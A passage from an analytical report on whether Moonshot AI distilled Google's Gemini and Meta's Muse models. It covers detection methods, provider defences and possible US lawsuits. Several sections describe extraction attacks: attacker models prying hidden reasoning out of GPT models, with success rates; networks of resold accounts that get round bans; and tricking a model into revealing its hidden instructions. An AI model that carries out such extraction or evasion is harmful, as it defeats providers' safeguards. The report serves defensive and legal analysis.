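A positive result can also mislead. Google announced in 2024 that it was watermarking text from the Gemini app, and people post such text online, so Moonshot could have collected some of it from the web. Google could check this by running the same test on models from companies that nobody suspects. If those models showed the same preference, the web would be the likely source. Google could also use a separate key to watermark its answers to a group of suspicious accounts. Web data would be a much less likely explanation if that key's pattern appeared in Kimi, because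 few of those answers should have been posted publicly.

All of this depends on Google or Meta having watermarked the answers that Moonshot received. Watermarking the Gemini app's text would not help if Moonshot used the API and Google didn't watermark the API's answers.

### Using the provider's logs to test Kimi

Without a watermark, Google could still use its records of the answers it sent. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so Google can calculate the exact probability Kimi assigns to any piece of text. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on, but a high probability alone doesn't prove that Kimi was trained on an answer, since Kimi might assign a high probability to any clear and conventional answer.

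Zhang, Das, Kamath and colleagues (2024) object in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that an investigator normally can't know how a model would have scored a text if it had not trained on it. They accept tests in which the text the developer could have received was chosen at random from several equally likely ones.

Google is in a good position to test whether Kimi trained on Gemini's answers. It could take 10,000 prompts from the suspicious accounts, along with the answers it sent, then have the same version of Gemini write a second answer to each prompt with the same settings and keep those answers private. If Kimi never trained on the answers Google sent, it should assign the sent answer a higher probability than the private one in about 5,000 cases, give or take 50. If it did so in 5,250 cases, chance alone would produce a result at least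 that high less than once in three million tests.

Google would need to have kept the answers and the exact version of Gemini that wrote them. It would also have to wait for the Kimi model's weights, and Kimi K4 has not been released. A positive result would show that Kimi was trained on those answers, or on text derived from them. It would not show that Moonshot had asked the questions, because a reseller could have sold Moonshot the transcripts. Google would still need account records or documents to connect Moonshot with the collection of the answers.

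### If Moonshot ran Meta's weights on its own machines

Meta loses most of these options if Moonshot downloaded Muse Spark Open or Llama. The prompts and answers would stay on Moonshot's computers, so Meta would have no logs to search for repeated prompts, no accounts to trace and no saved answers to compare with Kimi's preferences. The website that hosted the weights might have a record that someone at Moonshot downloaded them, but developers download open models for many lawful reasons, such as comparing them with their own.

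Meta probably couldn't rely on a watermark either. A provider normally adds one with the software that chooses each token, and Moonshot would be using its own. If Moonshot had instead sent its requests to a company that hosts Spark Open, that company might have useful logs, but Meta would need its cooperation to get them.

That leaves a comparison of style. Meta developed Spark Open and Wonder within weeks of each other, and their answers may well be similar. A test that traced Kimi's style to the Muse family might not distinguish Wonder, whose API terms forbid the training, from Spark Open, whose licence may allow it. Meta would then need Moonshot's own records of its training data, or someone who had worked on it.

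## How the companies have responded, and what they can do without a court

Neither Google nor Meta had commented on the Moonshot report or announced any action over it by the end of November 2026, though either may have privately closed accounts or written to Moonshot.

According to 自由時報, Google had already introduced safeguards after its February study of attempts to distil Gemini, including identifying models distilled from it. In written testimony to the US Senate in April, Toner (2026) noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all concluded that Chinese companies' distillation of their models breached their terms, because the purpose was to train direct competitors. Google would therefore find it hard to treat the same conduct by Moonshot as permitted.

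Meta has mainly responded by rewriting its API terms. It is not known to have published any account of a distillation campaign against its models, and Toner does not list it among the affected companies. One likely reason is that anyone could download Llama, so before Muse there was little reason to collect answers from Meta's models secretly. Meta may therefore have less experience than Google in recognising distillation, though it has removed fake accounts from Facebook for many years.

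### What the terms allow

A provider can close an account on much weaker evidence than it would need to win a lawsuit. Google's API terms let the company suspend a developer without notice if it reasonably believes the developer has broken the terms. Meta's August terms, as recorded by ConductAtlas, grant API access "subject to your compliance" with them. Customers also instruct Meta to keep their prompts and answers as needed to detect violations.

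The table lists the measures from easiest to hardest. It shows what each one depends on and whether it would still work if Moonshot had downloaded a model such as Muse Spark Open and run it on its own machines.

| Measure | Google's basis | Meta's basis | Effect on downloaded models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending accounts | Right to suspend on reasonable belief of a breach | Access depends on compliance | None |
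| Limiting rates and regions | Request limits and the list of available regions | Ban on evading limits, and the geographic policy | None |
| Checking identity | Freedom to refuse a customer | Freedom to refuse a customer | Slight, since other people can pass on copies |
| Hiding reasoning traces | Control over what the API returns | Control over what the API returns | None |
| Controlling resellers | Region limit and API prohibitions | Ban on resale without written permission | Depends on the licence and the host's terms |
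| Sharing information | Its own records, within privacy law | Its own records, within privacy law | Slight, since it has few records |
| Asking hosts to remove Kimi | The host's own rules, or a legal claim | The host's own rules, or a legal claim | Possible if Moonshot broke the licence |
| Publishing findings | No contract needed | No contract needed | Possible, but with less evidence |

### Suspending accounts

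OpenAI closes thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week for distillation, and the number rose sharply in the summer, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

A suspension stops an account's requests immediately, but the operator may have many more accounts. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned fraudulent accounts, others replaced them within hours. Anthropic found one network reselling access that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

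Losing a single account barely affects such a network. The accounts that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot used to relay customers' requests to Claude averaged only about 55 requests each over ten days, or five to six a day. If Google closed one such account every hour, the network would hardly slow down. OpenAI instead looks for linked accounts and closes the whole group together, which is much more disruptive because the operator has to rebuild everything at once.

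Closing accounts in groups also makes a mistake more harmful. In the network that Anthropic found, distillation requests were mixed with those of unrelated customers, so some people who only wanted cheap access to Claude would have lost it. Google and Meta would need to give such customers a quick way to appeal.

### Limits on rates, regions and identity

Rate limits would do little against a network of accounts that each send five or six requests a day. A developer testing a new app can easily send that many in a minute, so any limit low enough to catch the network would make the API useless to ordinary customers. Limits are more useful against someone with only a few accounts, because they force that person to wait or get more accounts.

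Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries. Google's regional limit does not exclude a Moonshot affiliate in Singapore. Google could exclude such affiliates by adopting an ownership rule like Anthropic's, but it would then lose every Chinese-owned customer in Singapore, including companies that only want Gemini to answer their customers' questions. To enforce the rule, it would also have to find out who owns each customer.

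That requires identity checks. Anthropic has tightened them for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that distillers had exploited most. Johnson reports that OpenAI also improved its controls on new accounts after the July campaign. These measures mean delays and paperwork for honest users, especially for students and very young companies, which have few documents to show.

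Johnson also reports that security experts at Google and other companies have seen Chinese developers turn to black and grey markets for thousands of individual accounts. An account that a real person opened and later sold has already passed the identity check, so a provider would have to repeat the check when the account's behaviour changed, such as when a hobbyist's account began sending programming problems all night.

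### Hiding the model's reasoning

Providers can also limit what customers get from their models. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) explains that distillation gives companies a reason to hide token probabilities, summarise reasoning traces or restrict how people interact with their models. OpenAI already shows users only a summary of its models' reasoning.

OpenAI tested how much the full traces would help a competitor and reported the results on 20 November in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI had a model of GPT-6 Astra's class do programming and defensive security work. It then trained one copy of a weaker model on the summaries that users can see and another on the full traces. Both copies also had a short round of reinforcement learning before OpenAI tested them.

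| Test and reasoning allowance | Trained on summaries | Trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, about 520,000 tokens | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, about 520,000 tokens | 30.6% | 38.4% |
| ExploitBench, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |

ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers. With the largest allowance, the copy trained on full traces did clearly better on both security tests. With a small allowance, the order reversed on ExploitBench, perhaps because that copy had learned to reason at length and used up its allowance before finishing.

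The results support hiding the traces, but they also show that a competitor can do fairly well without them. The copy that saw only summaries scored 73% as high as the copy that saw full traces on ExploitBench, and 80% as high on SEC-bench Pro. Some of that skill must have come from the original model and the reinforcement learning, not just the summaries. Even if Google hid all of Gemini's reasoning, Moonshot could keep training Kimi on Gemini's final answers.

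Researchers have therefore tried to make the visible text less useful for training. *The Distillation Game* describes a defence that needs little extra computation, in which the provider's model and a stand-in for the competitor's model jointly determine each answer, so that the provider can hold back what would teach the most. Its main result, however, is that a competitor giving more weight to the most valuable examples recovered much more skill in mathematics than earlier tests of such defences had suggested. The paper concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

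Chinese developers also appear to expect such defences. According to eSecurity Planet, the American agencies' September notice describes attempts to find out whether a provider had changed its model's behaviour to hinder distillation.

### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures measure

OpenAI's best-known figure comes from an internal test of attempts to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning. Six AI models acted as attackers, with only the information an outside customer would have, and adjusted their approach based on the target's replies. When they sought the reasoning behind an earlier answer, they succeeded on average 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its launch safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

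An attacker can respond to a low success rate by trying more often. It would need about 270 times as many attempts to get as many old traces as before, and about 25 times as many to get current ones. This is a large improvement, because each attempt costs money and gives OpenAI another chance to notice the account. But the two rates come from different models as well as different safeguards, so the safeguards may not account for the whole change.

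The figure does not measure distillation in general. A developer can collect GPT-6.2 Astra's ordinary answers for distillation without extracting its hidden reasoning, and the new safeguards might not prevent that.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published on 12 October, reports early evidence suggesting that new safeguards had cut the amount of data harvested by actual distillers by around 90 to 99%. 日本時事新聞 describes this as a fall in the reasoning extracted through Anthropic's own platform, which would leave out access to Claude through other companies' clouds. Anthropic can also count only the extraction it notices, so it could not tell from its records whether a distiller had given up or had learned to avoid detection.

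At the low end of that range, a 90% drop would have cut the 23 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot to 2.3 million, which might still have been enough for useful post-training. A 99% drop would have left 230,000, which might have been too few, since DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples for its Llama-based model.

Some evidence that the safeguards work comes from outside the two companies. A source cited in The Business Times said increasingly effective safeguards were partly to blame for the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5, and the source on Moonshot said much the same about Moonshot's work. But if the Moonshot account is right, part of their effect was to move the collecting to Google and Meta. Developers can switch quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese developer, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within 24 hours.

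### What the safeguards cost honest developers

OpenAI's new models discard their hidden reasoning if a developer changes an earlier part of the conversation. Developers often have good reasons to do this, such as shortening a long log to make the next request cheaper. The model must then redo its reasoning, which takes more time and tokens and can produce a worse answer. OpenAI advises developers to add to a conversation without editing what is already there, or to shorten it with OpenAI's own tool.

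O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for the hidden tokens and need to see them. When a program runs for hours unsupervised, the first sign of a mistake often appears in its reasoning, and someone who can read that reasoning may be able to stop the program before it deletes a database. The objection is fair, because a summary may leave out the sentence that would have revealed the problem.

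Anthropic says its new checks mistakenly block under 0.1% of legitimate requests. For a service that handles 100 million requests a day, a rate just below that could mean nearly 100,000 mistakes daily. Anthropic also charges for blocked requests and has asked some developers to redesign their software. OpenAI's November document gives no equivalent error rate, so developers cannot easily compare the two approaches.

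Google and Meta would face the same trade-off. They may also have had to fix the flaw behind the July campaign, which OpenAI said existed in other companies' models.

### Resellers and cloud partners

A company that Google blocks can try to reach the models by another route. The September notice describes Chinese developers sending requests through the providers' own APIs, cloud companies, aggregators and grey-market resellers, and switching automatically when one route closed. Google or Meta would therefore need its partners to block the company at about the same time.

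Since 20 November, OpenAI has required advance approval for any service that connects other people directly to its models, but not for a company that only builds a model into its own app. Meta already bars resale without written permission. Google could copy OpenAI's approval system or bring back its old ban on using its models to power another API. Small aggregators, which let developers compare many models through one account, would bear most of the burden.

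OpenAI also specified that customers may not create training data or tasks, grade or rank answers, or select data to help build a substitute for its models. This applies to work done for someone else, even if the customer never trains a model. Google's clause against using its service to develop competing models probably covers all of this already, but Google could avoid several arguments with Moonshot by adopting a similar list.

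Cloud partners are harder to supervise. Meta doesn't see what the partners' customers send to its models, so it would depend on the partners to notice a distillation campaign and act. Meta could require this in its contracts, but the customers would then have to accept closer monitoring, which a hospital or a bank might refuse.

### Sharing information with other laboratories

Several companies may each see only a small part of the same campaign. If a reseller's customers send 5,000 requests to each of Gemini, Claude and GPT-6.2 Astra, the traffic may not stand out to any of the three companies. When one of them identifies the reseller's servers, it can warn the others.

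OpenAI, Anthropic and Google coordinate against unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, according to an article from Fudan University. OpenAI shared information about the July campaign through the forum. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. When it named Chinese companies in February, partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms supported some of its attributions.

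OpenAI and Anthropic say they have already linked accounts to Moonshot. Google could check whether the same servers or payment details appear in its own records, and this may be its most useful step for the least effort. It would not have to share anyone's prompts.

One company's mistake could spread to the others and harm honest customers. If Anthropic wrongly listed a small data company as a distiller and Google and OpenAI relied on the list, the data company could lose three suppliers in a day. Rivals that agree on whom to refuse also risk violating competition law, so it is safer for them to share evidence and decide separately.

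### Removing Kimi and publishing the findings

Google and Meta could ask a site such as Hugging Face to take down a Kimi model trained on their models' answers. Neither is known to have asked, and their terms would not help much, because the site never promised to exclude models like Kimi. A copyright notice like the ones Meta has sent over Llama would not apply either, since Kimi would contain no copy of Meta's material. The site might still remove the model if its own rules were broad enough, or if it feared a lawsuit.

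Removal would come too late to be very effective. Thousands of developers can download a popular model in its first days, and they could keep sharing it. Those who had built products on Kimi would lose an official source of updates even though they had done nothing wrong. Google or Meta could more easily stop offering Kimi on any platform it runs.

Google and Meta can publish their findings without anyone's permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, gives a conclusion without technical evidence. Anthropic has published two reports, and in February it gave some of the grounds for its conclusion. Anthropic's approach is more persuasive, but distillers can also learn from it which details to hide. Google or Meta could limit that risk by letting an outside investigator examine the evidence and publish only the conclusion.

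### What the US government has done

The companies can also take their evidence to the government. The National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly issued the September notice. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed public account of the subject. The agencies described distillation as the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' strategy for developing models. But the notice is a warning and imposes no penalty on the companies it names.

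The News International's *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios of the White House made his July accusation against Moonshot in a post on X. The post has no legal effect. The Fudan University article traces the government's escalation to a step Kratsios took on 23 April and describes bills against distillation advancing in both the House and the Senate.

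No such bill appears to have become law by late November. On 20 November OpenAI was still calling for legislation that would let the government identify and sanction foreign actors who extract American models' capabilities. The late-November reports on Moonshot discuss its troubles with Washington at length but mention no sanction for distillation.

The computing rule of 19 November is in force, but it doesn't depend on whether Moonshot copied anyone's answers, so Moonshot could stop distilling and still be unable to rent advanced American chips. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, explains that a company supplying these chips to a data centre outside the United States needs an export licence if the data centre provides Chinese companies with more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s. Constantin says the data centre needs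 the licence. On either account, the duty falls on Moonshot's suppliers, and the government enforces it.

The rule would also do little to stop Moonshot from collecting answers. Sending prompts to Gemini takes an internet connection and money, but hardly any chips. Even running Muse Spark Open would not take many. Its 816 billion parameters take up 816 gigabytes at one byte each, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers with eight H100s each should be enough. A data centre with no other Chinese customers could run more than forty pairs of these servers for Moonshot without reaching the threshold.

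The rule could, however, make it harder to train a model as large as Kimi K4. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes that a distilled model's capability depends partly on how many outputs its developer can get and partly on the computing power available to train it. Google and Meta can restrict the outputs of models they run, and the government is trying to restrict the computing power.

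Officials may also care less about some breaches than Google and Meta do. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) reserves the term "adversarial distillation" for extraction that relies on unauthorised access and serves a foreign adversary. An American start-up that trained a competing model on Gemini's answers would break Google's terms without meeting that definition. Moonshot might not meet it either if it had downloaded Spark Open lawfully and later broken a condition of Meta's licence.

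## What Google and Meta could claim in court

Google's and Meta's best claim against Moonshot would be breach of contract. Either company would have a reasonable chance of winning if Moonshot opened the accounts itself, although Moonshot could argue that US copyright law overrides the contract. Claims for copyright infringement, theft of trade secrets or unauthorised access to computers would be harder to win. Even a successful claim might bring little money, and the winner could struggle to collect it from a company in Beijing.

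### Lawsuits over distillation so far

As of early December 2026, no American AI developer appears to have sued a Chinese one over distillation. Gizmodo notes that Anthropic accused Chinese companies of breaking its terms, not of doing anything clearly illegal. Sarah Tishler, a Boston litigator, found no published decision directly on point when she wrote *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* for Beck Reed Riden in 2026.

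The closest case is between two companies that make medical AI tools. According to RIIPL, an information-law institute at Rutgers University, OpenEvidence alleged in a complaint of 26 February 2025 that extracting data from a generative AI system was both a breach of contract and a theft of trade secrets. It accused a competitor of tricking its model into revealing the model's hidden instructions. Distillation differs because it collects answers that the provider meant its customers to have, rather than a particular secret text.

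In June 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade-secret claims against OpenAI, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. The claims concerned former xAI employees, not distillation. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* explains that xAI had not alleged facts connecting OpenAI itself to what those employees took. Google or Meta could lose at the same early stage if it could show only that people with some link to Moonshot had collected answers.

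### Breach of contract

Google's API terms and Meta's Llama licence are both governed by California law. To win a claim for breach of contract under that law, Google would have to prove that it had a contract with Moonshot, that it met its own obligations under the contract, that Moonshot broke the contract, and that the breach caused Google a loss.

Proving that a contract exists is easy if Moonshot opened the account. Most American courts enforce online terms if the user had reasonable notice of them and did something to show agreement. A developer has to accept Google's terms to get an API key. Someone who gave a false name would still have accepted the terms, but would be harder to identify.

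In January 2024 Meta lost a case against Bright Data, a company that collects data from websites. The judge held that Meta's terms didn't apply because Bright Data had collected public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in to an account. That ruling is little help to Moonshot, since the Gemini and Muse APIs require an account.

A contract with Moonshot is much harder to prove if someone else held the account. Suppose a data company opens Gemini accounts and sells the answers to Moonshot. If Moonshot asked the company to open the accounts on its behalf, the company is its agent, and Moonshot is a party to Google's terms. If the company collects the answers on its own initiative and offers them to several buyers, Moonshot has probably made no promise to Google. Buying the answers later would not normally change that, because a buyer can adopt someone else's contract only if that person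 claimed to be acting for the buyer.

Google could then sue Moonshot for inducing the data company to break its contract. It would have to prove that Moonshot knew about the contract and meant to cause the breach. After a year of public accusations, Moonshot would find it hard to deny knowing that American providers forbid distillation. A low price might also be evidence of what Moonshot knew. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* summarises a ChinaTalk report that vendors in China sell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the usual price. A company that paid so little for Gemini would have had good reason to suspect that the seller was breaking Google's rules. But Google's claim would be weak if Moonshot made a single purchase of data that the data company had already collected, because that is not the same as persuading it to collect more.

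*License to Distill*, an analysis by the investment firm Variant, treats getting access to a model's answers and training on them as separate legal questions.

### Whether copyright law overrides the contract

The most serious legal defence is preemption, the rule that federal law displaces state law in certain areas. The Copyright Act sets what authors may control and what everyone may copy, and it bars states from creating equivalent rights. Moonshot could argue that Google and Meta are using contracts, which are governed by state law, to control text that copyright law lets anyone copy.

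*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) makes the fullest version of this argument. It starts from the premise that AI companies own no copyright in their models' answers and probably none in the weights. They therefore have nothing to license and must rely on their customers' promises. If those promises stop a customer from reusing the answers, the company has gained by contract roughly the control that copyright law does not give it. Henderson and Lemley conclude that bans on training competitors are the terms courts are least likely to enforce, and that these bans deserve to fail because they restrict competition.

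American courts disagree about the legal rule on which this argument depends:

| Case | What the defendant did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (Seventh Circuit, 1996) | Resold telephone listings from a disc whose licence forbade commercial use | The contract was enforceable, because it bound only those who agreed to it |
| *Genius v. Google* (Second Circuit, 2022) | Allegedly copied song lyrics from a website whose terms forbade it | Copyright law displaced the contract claim |
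| *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (California district court, 2024) | Collected and sold public posts from X | Copyright law displaced X's contract and tort claims over the collecting and selling |

In the last of these cases, Judge William Alsup relied on a broader form of preemption, which asks whether a state-law claim would frustrate the purposes of the Copyright Act. X did not own its users' posts, yet it wanted to decide who could copy them. Alsup thought this would create a private copyright system and deprive people of fair use, the rule that permits some copying without the copyright owner's consent. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on training competitors has the same faults.

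Google's position is better than X's in some respects. X's posts were already public, whereas Gemini writes an answer only when a customer asks for one, and Google normally charges for it. Enforcing Google's terms against that customer would not stop anyone else from using a similar answer. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?* makes the related point that API customers never get the product without restrictions and accept the provider's conditions in return for access.

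Alsup also distinguished X's standard terms from a contract that two sophisticated companies had negotiated. Moonshot is a sophisticated company, but it presumably accepted standard terms, so the distinction could help either side.

In November 2022 a federal judge in California found that hiQ, a data company, had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site in bulk and having contractors use fake accounts. The parties then settled, with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. That result is a useful precedent for Google, though the dispute was not based on Alsup's broader kind of preemption.

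The strength of a claim also depends on how the restriction is worded. Google's competing-model clause limits how a customer uses the service, so it doesn't closely resemble a right to control copying. Meta's Muse terms also restrict the outputs themselves, which makes a breach easier to prove but looks more like copyright, and so is more open to a preemption defence. The bans on fake accounts, evading limits and using the service from unapproved places are the safest from that defence because copyright law has nothing equivalent. A careful plaintiff would include breaches of these bans in its complaint even if it cared mainly about distillation.

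Federal courts in California follow the Ninth Circuit, and scholars disagree about its position on preemption. In 2017 the law professor Guy Rub counted it among the courts that follow *ProCD*, but Henderson and Lemley think it may have moved towards the Second Circuit's view. Alsup's ruling doesn't bind other judges. Google would probably defeat the preemption defence against a company that held its own account, but Moonshot would have a serious argument on appeal.

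Moonshot could also argue that a ban on building competitors violates California's law against restraints of trade. The state's supreme court held in *Ixchel v. Biogen* (2020) that courts should judge such terms in contracts between businesses by their effect on competition. Google would respond that Moonshot remains free to compete without Gemini's help. That answer would probably be enough while developers can choose among several strong models, but it would be weaker if every leading provider imposed the same ban.

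### Copyright

To prove infringement, Google or Meta would have to own a copyright and show that Moonshot copied the protected material. A claim over their models' ordinary answers would almost certainly fail. American copyright law requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025. Any copyright in an answer would more likely belong to the customer, whose prompt may contain original writing. Both companies also tell customers that they don't claim to own the answers.

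Copyright protection for model weights is less certain. A training program adjusts them automatically, so Henderson and Lemley doubt that they have a human author. They also consider weights functional, like a method or process, which copyright doesn't protect. Meta could compare its weights to the machine-readable version of a computer program, which copyright protects even though people can't easily read it. Henderson and Lemley reply that a programmer writes the original program by hand, whereas nobody chooses the individual weights. Their reasoning is persuasive, but no American court has settled the question.

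Whether copyright protects model weights would matter little for ordinary distillation, because Kimi would contain no copy of Gemini's or Llama's weights. It would matter if Moonshot kept running Llama after Meta ended Moonshot's licence, because running a model means copying its weights into a computer's memory, and Moonshot would no longer have permission to do that.

Meta might also try to enforce the Llama naming rule through copyright. That would depend on whether the rule is a condition of the licence or merely a promise. Someone who copies without meeting a condition has no permission and infringes the copyright, whereas breaking a promise is a breach of contract.

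*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the best precedent for Meta. Robert Jacobsen released free software for controlling model trains, under a licence that required people who modified and distributed it to credit the source and describe their changes. A competitor copied some of the files without meeting those requirements. The Federal Circuit held that the requirements were conditions, partly because the licence allowed copying "provided that" the user followed them.

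Under the Llama 4 licence, a developer "shall" put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name, which sounds more like a promise than a condition. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), the Ninth Circuit also required a connection between the broken term and one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying or distribution. Blizzard's terms forbade World of Warcraft players to use programs that played the game for them. The court found that players who used one broke the contract but did not infringe Blizzard's copyright, because using the program did not involve copying the game in a forbidden way.

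The same reasoning would defeat Meta's copyright claim, because releasing Kimi under the wrong name would not copy or distribute Llama. The naming requirement is therefore probably a promise, and Meta would have to sue for breach of contract.

### Trade secrets

Federal trade secret law protects information that is valuable because other people don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The owner must also show that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it improperly. Gemini's weights easily qualify as secret, but an ordinary Gemini answer does not, since Google gives it to a customer who may publish it.

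Google could argue that millions of answers together reveal something no single answer does. Beck Reed Riden points to *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), in which the defendants used a bot to take more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. The Eleventh Circuit held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up an individual quote, because no human could have collected so many.

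The comparison holds for scale, but Compulife's quotes came from an existing database, and the bot copied a large part of it. Google has no existing collection of Gemini answers for Moonshot to copy. Google would have to describe the secret as Gemini's ability to produce answers, and a judge might find that too vague.

Moonshot's main defence would be reverse engineering, which means studying a product to learn how it works. Federal trade-secret law explicitly permits it. Henderson and Lemley add that a company selling access to the public can claim secrecy only if an enforceable contract requires it, so the preemption argument applies here too. Legal Layer objects that the right to reverse engineer belongs to someone who owns a product outright, not to someone who accepted conditions and broke them. It also treats fake accounts as a sign of improper means. Tishler considers it an open question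 whether breaking the terms turns reverse engineering into theft.

Google would have a much stronger case if Moonshot had extracted Gemini's hidden reasoning, which Google withholds from customers. OpenAI would be a better plaintiff for this claim because it has accused Moonshot-linked users of trying to extract hidden reasoning from its models.

A trade-secret claim is attractive because it can reach conduct abroad. In *Motorola v. Hytera* (2024), the Seventh Circuit let Motorola recover the profits that Hytera, a Chinese company, had made from sales around the world, because part of the wrongdoing took place in the United States. But Motorola could show that Hytera had taken its confidential files and source code. Google could point only to its models' answers, and would still have to prove that Moonshot had used them.

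### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his access, because he was allowed to use the database, even though he broke the rules on its use. By the same logic, a customer who is allowed to ask Gemini questions doesn't commit unauthorised access by training a competing model on the answers.

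The claim is stronger if Google had already told Moonshot to stay off its services. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), Facebook had sent Power Ventures a written demand to stop and had blocked its IP addresses. Power Ventures got around the blocks, and the Ninth Circuit held that its continued access was unauthorised. Facebook eventually won only about $80,000. If Google closed Moonshot's accounts, told it in writing to stop and then caught it opening new accounts under false names, Google could rely on this precedent. It might recover the cost of investigating the accounts, but probably not its losses from competing with a better Kimi.

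A separate federal law forbids bypassing technical measures that protect copyrighted works. It fits distillation poorly because the models' answers have no copyright to protect. Google used this law in December 2025 to sue SerpApi, a company that collects Google's search results. It based the claim on other people's copyrighted material that appears in those results. Henderson and Lemley had suggested that companies like Google might avoid suing scrapers because they depend on scraping themselves. The SerpApi case suggests that Google is willing to sue anyway, at least when it can choose a law that doesn't threaten its own data collection.

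### Google's and Meta's own training data

Moonshot would point out that Google and Meta trained their models on other people's work. Jenkins (2026) suggests in *You wouldn’t steal a car or clone Claude* that Anthropic's complaint is about conduct similar to its own. Meta is still defending lawsuits over its training data, including one filed in July 2026 by textbook authors who say it trained Llama on their books without permission or payment, according to Law360's *Meta Hit With Textbook Authors' IP Suit Over AI Training*.

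A formal defence of "unclean hands" would probably fail. A judge can refuse to help a plaintiff who has acted wrongly, but the misconduct normally has to concern the same dealings as the lawsuit. How Meta obtained textbooks for Llama has little to do with what Moonshot promised when it opened a Muse account.

The inconsistency could still hurt Google or Meta indirectly. Both argue that training on public text is fair use, and Henderson and Lemley think a judge who notices the inconsistency may be more willing to follow Alsup on preemption. If Google won, websites that accuse it of breaking their terms could also cite the ruling as precedent. That gives Google some reason to settle, or to base its claim on fake accounts, since few websites could accuse Google of using them.

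Moonshot could also argue that everyone in the industry distils. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, who calls distillation a widely adopted technique. Elon Musk gave this argument some support when he testified in 2026 that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. But common practice doesn't excuse a company that has promised not to engage in it. The argument might help Moonshot more in resisting an injunction if Google had ignored similar conduct by American customers.

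### What a court could award

Suppose Moonshot collected 46 billion tokens of Gemini answers, the amount estimated earlier for the Claude exchanges. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 at $12 per million output tokens for prompts of ordinary length. At that price, the answers would cost:

$$\frac{46{,}000{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \$12 = \$552{,}000$$

Moonshot might have paid much less:

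| How Moonshot bought the answers | Price per million tokens | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Google's standard API price | $12 | $552,000 |
| Half price, Google's discount for requests that can wait | $6 | $276,000 |
| A reseller charging a tenth of the standard price | $1.20 | $55,200 |

Google also charges for the reasoning Gemini does before it answers, so the real bill could be several times higher. Newer models may also have different prices. But even at five times the standard price, the total would be less than $3 million.

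These fees are a poor measure of Google's loss. If Moonshot paid them, Google can hardly claim money it has already received as damages. Contract damages are meant to put Google in the position it would have been in if Moonshot had kept its promise. In that case, Google would have received no fees from Moonshot, but it might have kept customers who later moved to Kimi.

That loss could be much larger. If Google lost $20 million in Gemini sales to an improved Kimi, and would have kept half as profit, its lost profit would be $10 million. But Google would have to show that those customers left because training on Gemini's answers had improved Kimi. Many could have chosen Kimi for its price or because they could download it. Kimi might also have been nearly as good without Gemini's answers, especially if Moonshot also trained it on answers from other companies' models.

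Contract law normally compensates the plaintiff's loss rather than taking the defendant's savings. Google would still have Gemini, so its development costs would not measure its loss. A distiller can avoid part of the expense of developing a model, which for OpenAI's GPT-5 was reportedly more than $2 billion, according to Beck Reed Riden. A trade-secret claim would let Google seek Moonshot's savings, and a court could award additional damages of up to twice that amount if Moonshot had acted wilfully.

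A copyright claim would be even more valuable, because an owner who registered a work in time can claim a fixed amount for each infringed work without proving any loss. That threat helps explain why Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, over copies it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries (Fortune, 2026). Google cannot make a similar threat over Gemini's answers.

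An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, could therefore matter more than damages. A judge could order Moonshot to stop collecting answers, delete those it had saved, and stop training on them. Google might also ask the judge to block the release of Kimi K4. The judge would hesitate to do so if Gemini's answers were a small part of K4's training data, and might instead have Moonshot retrain the model without them.

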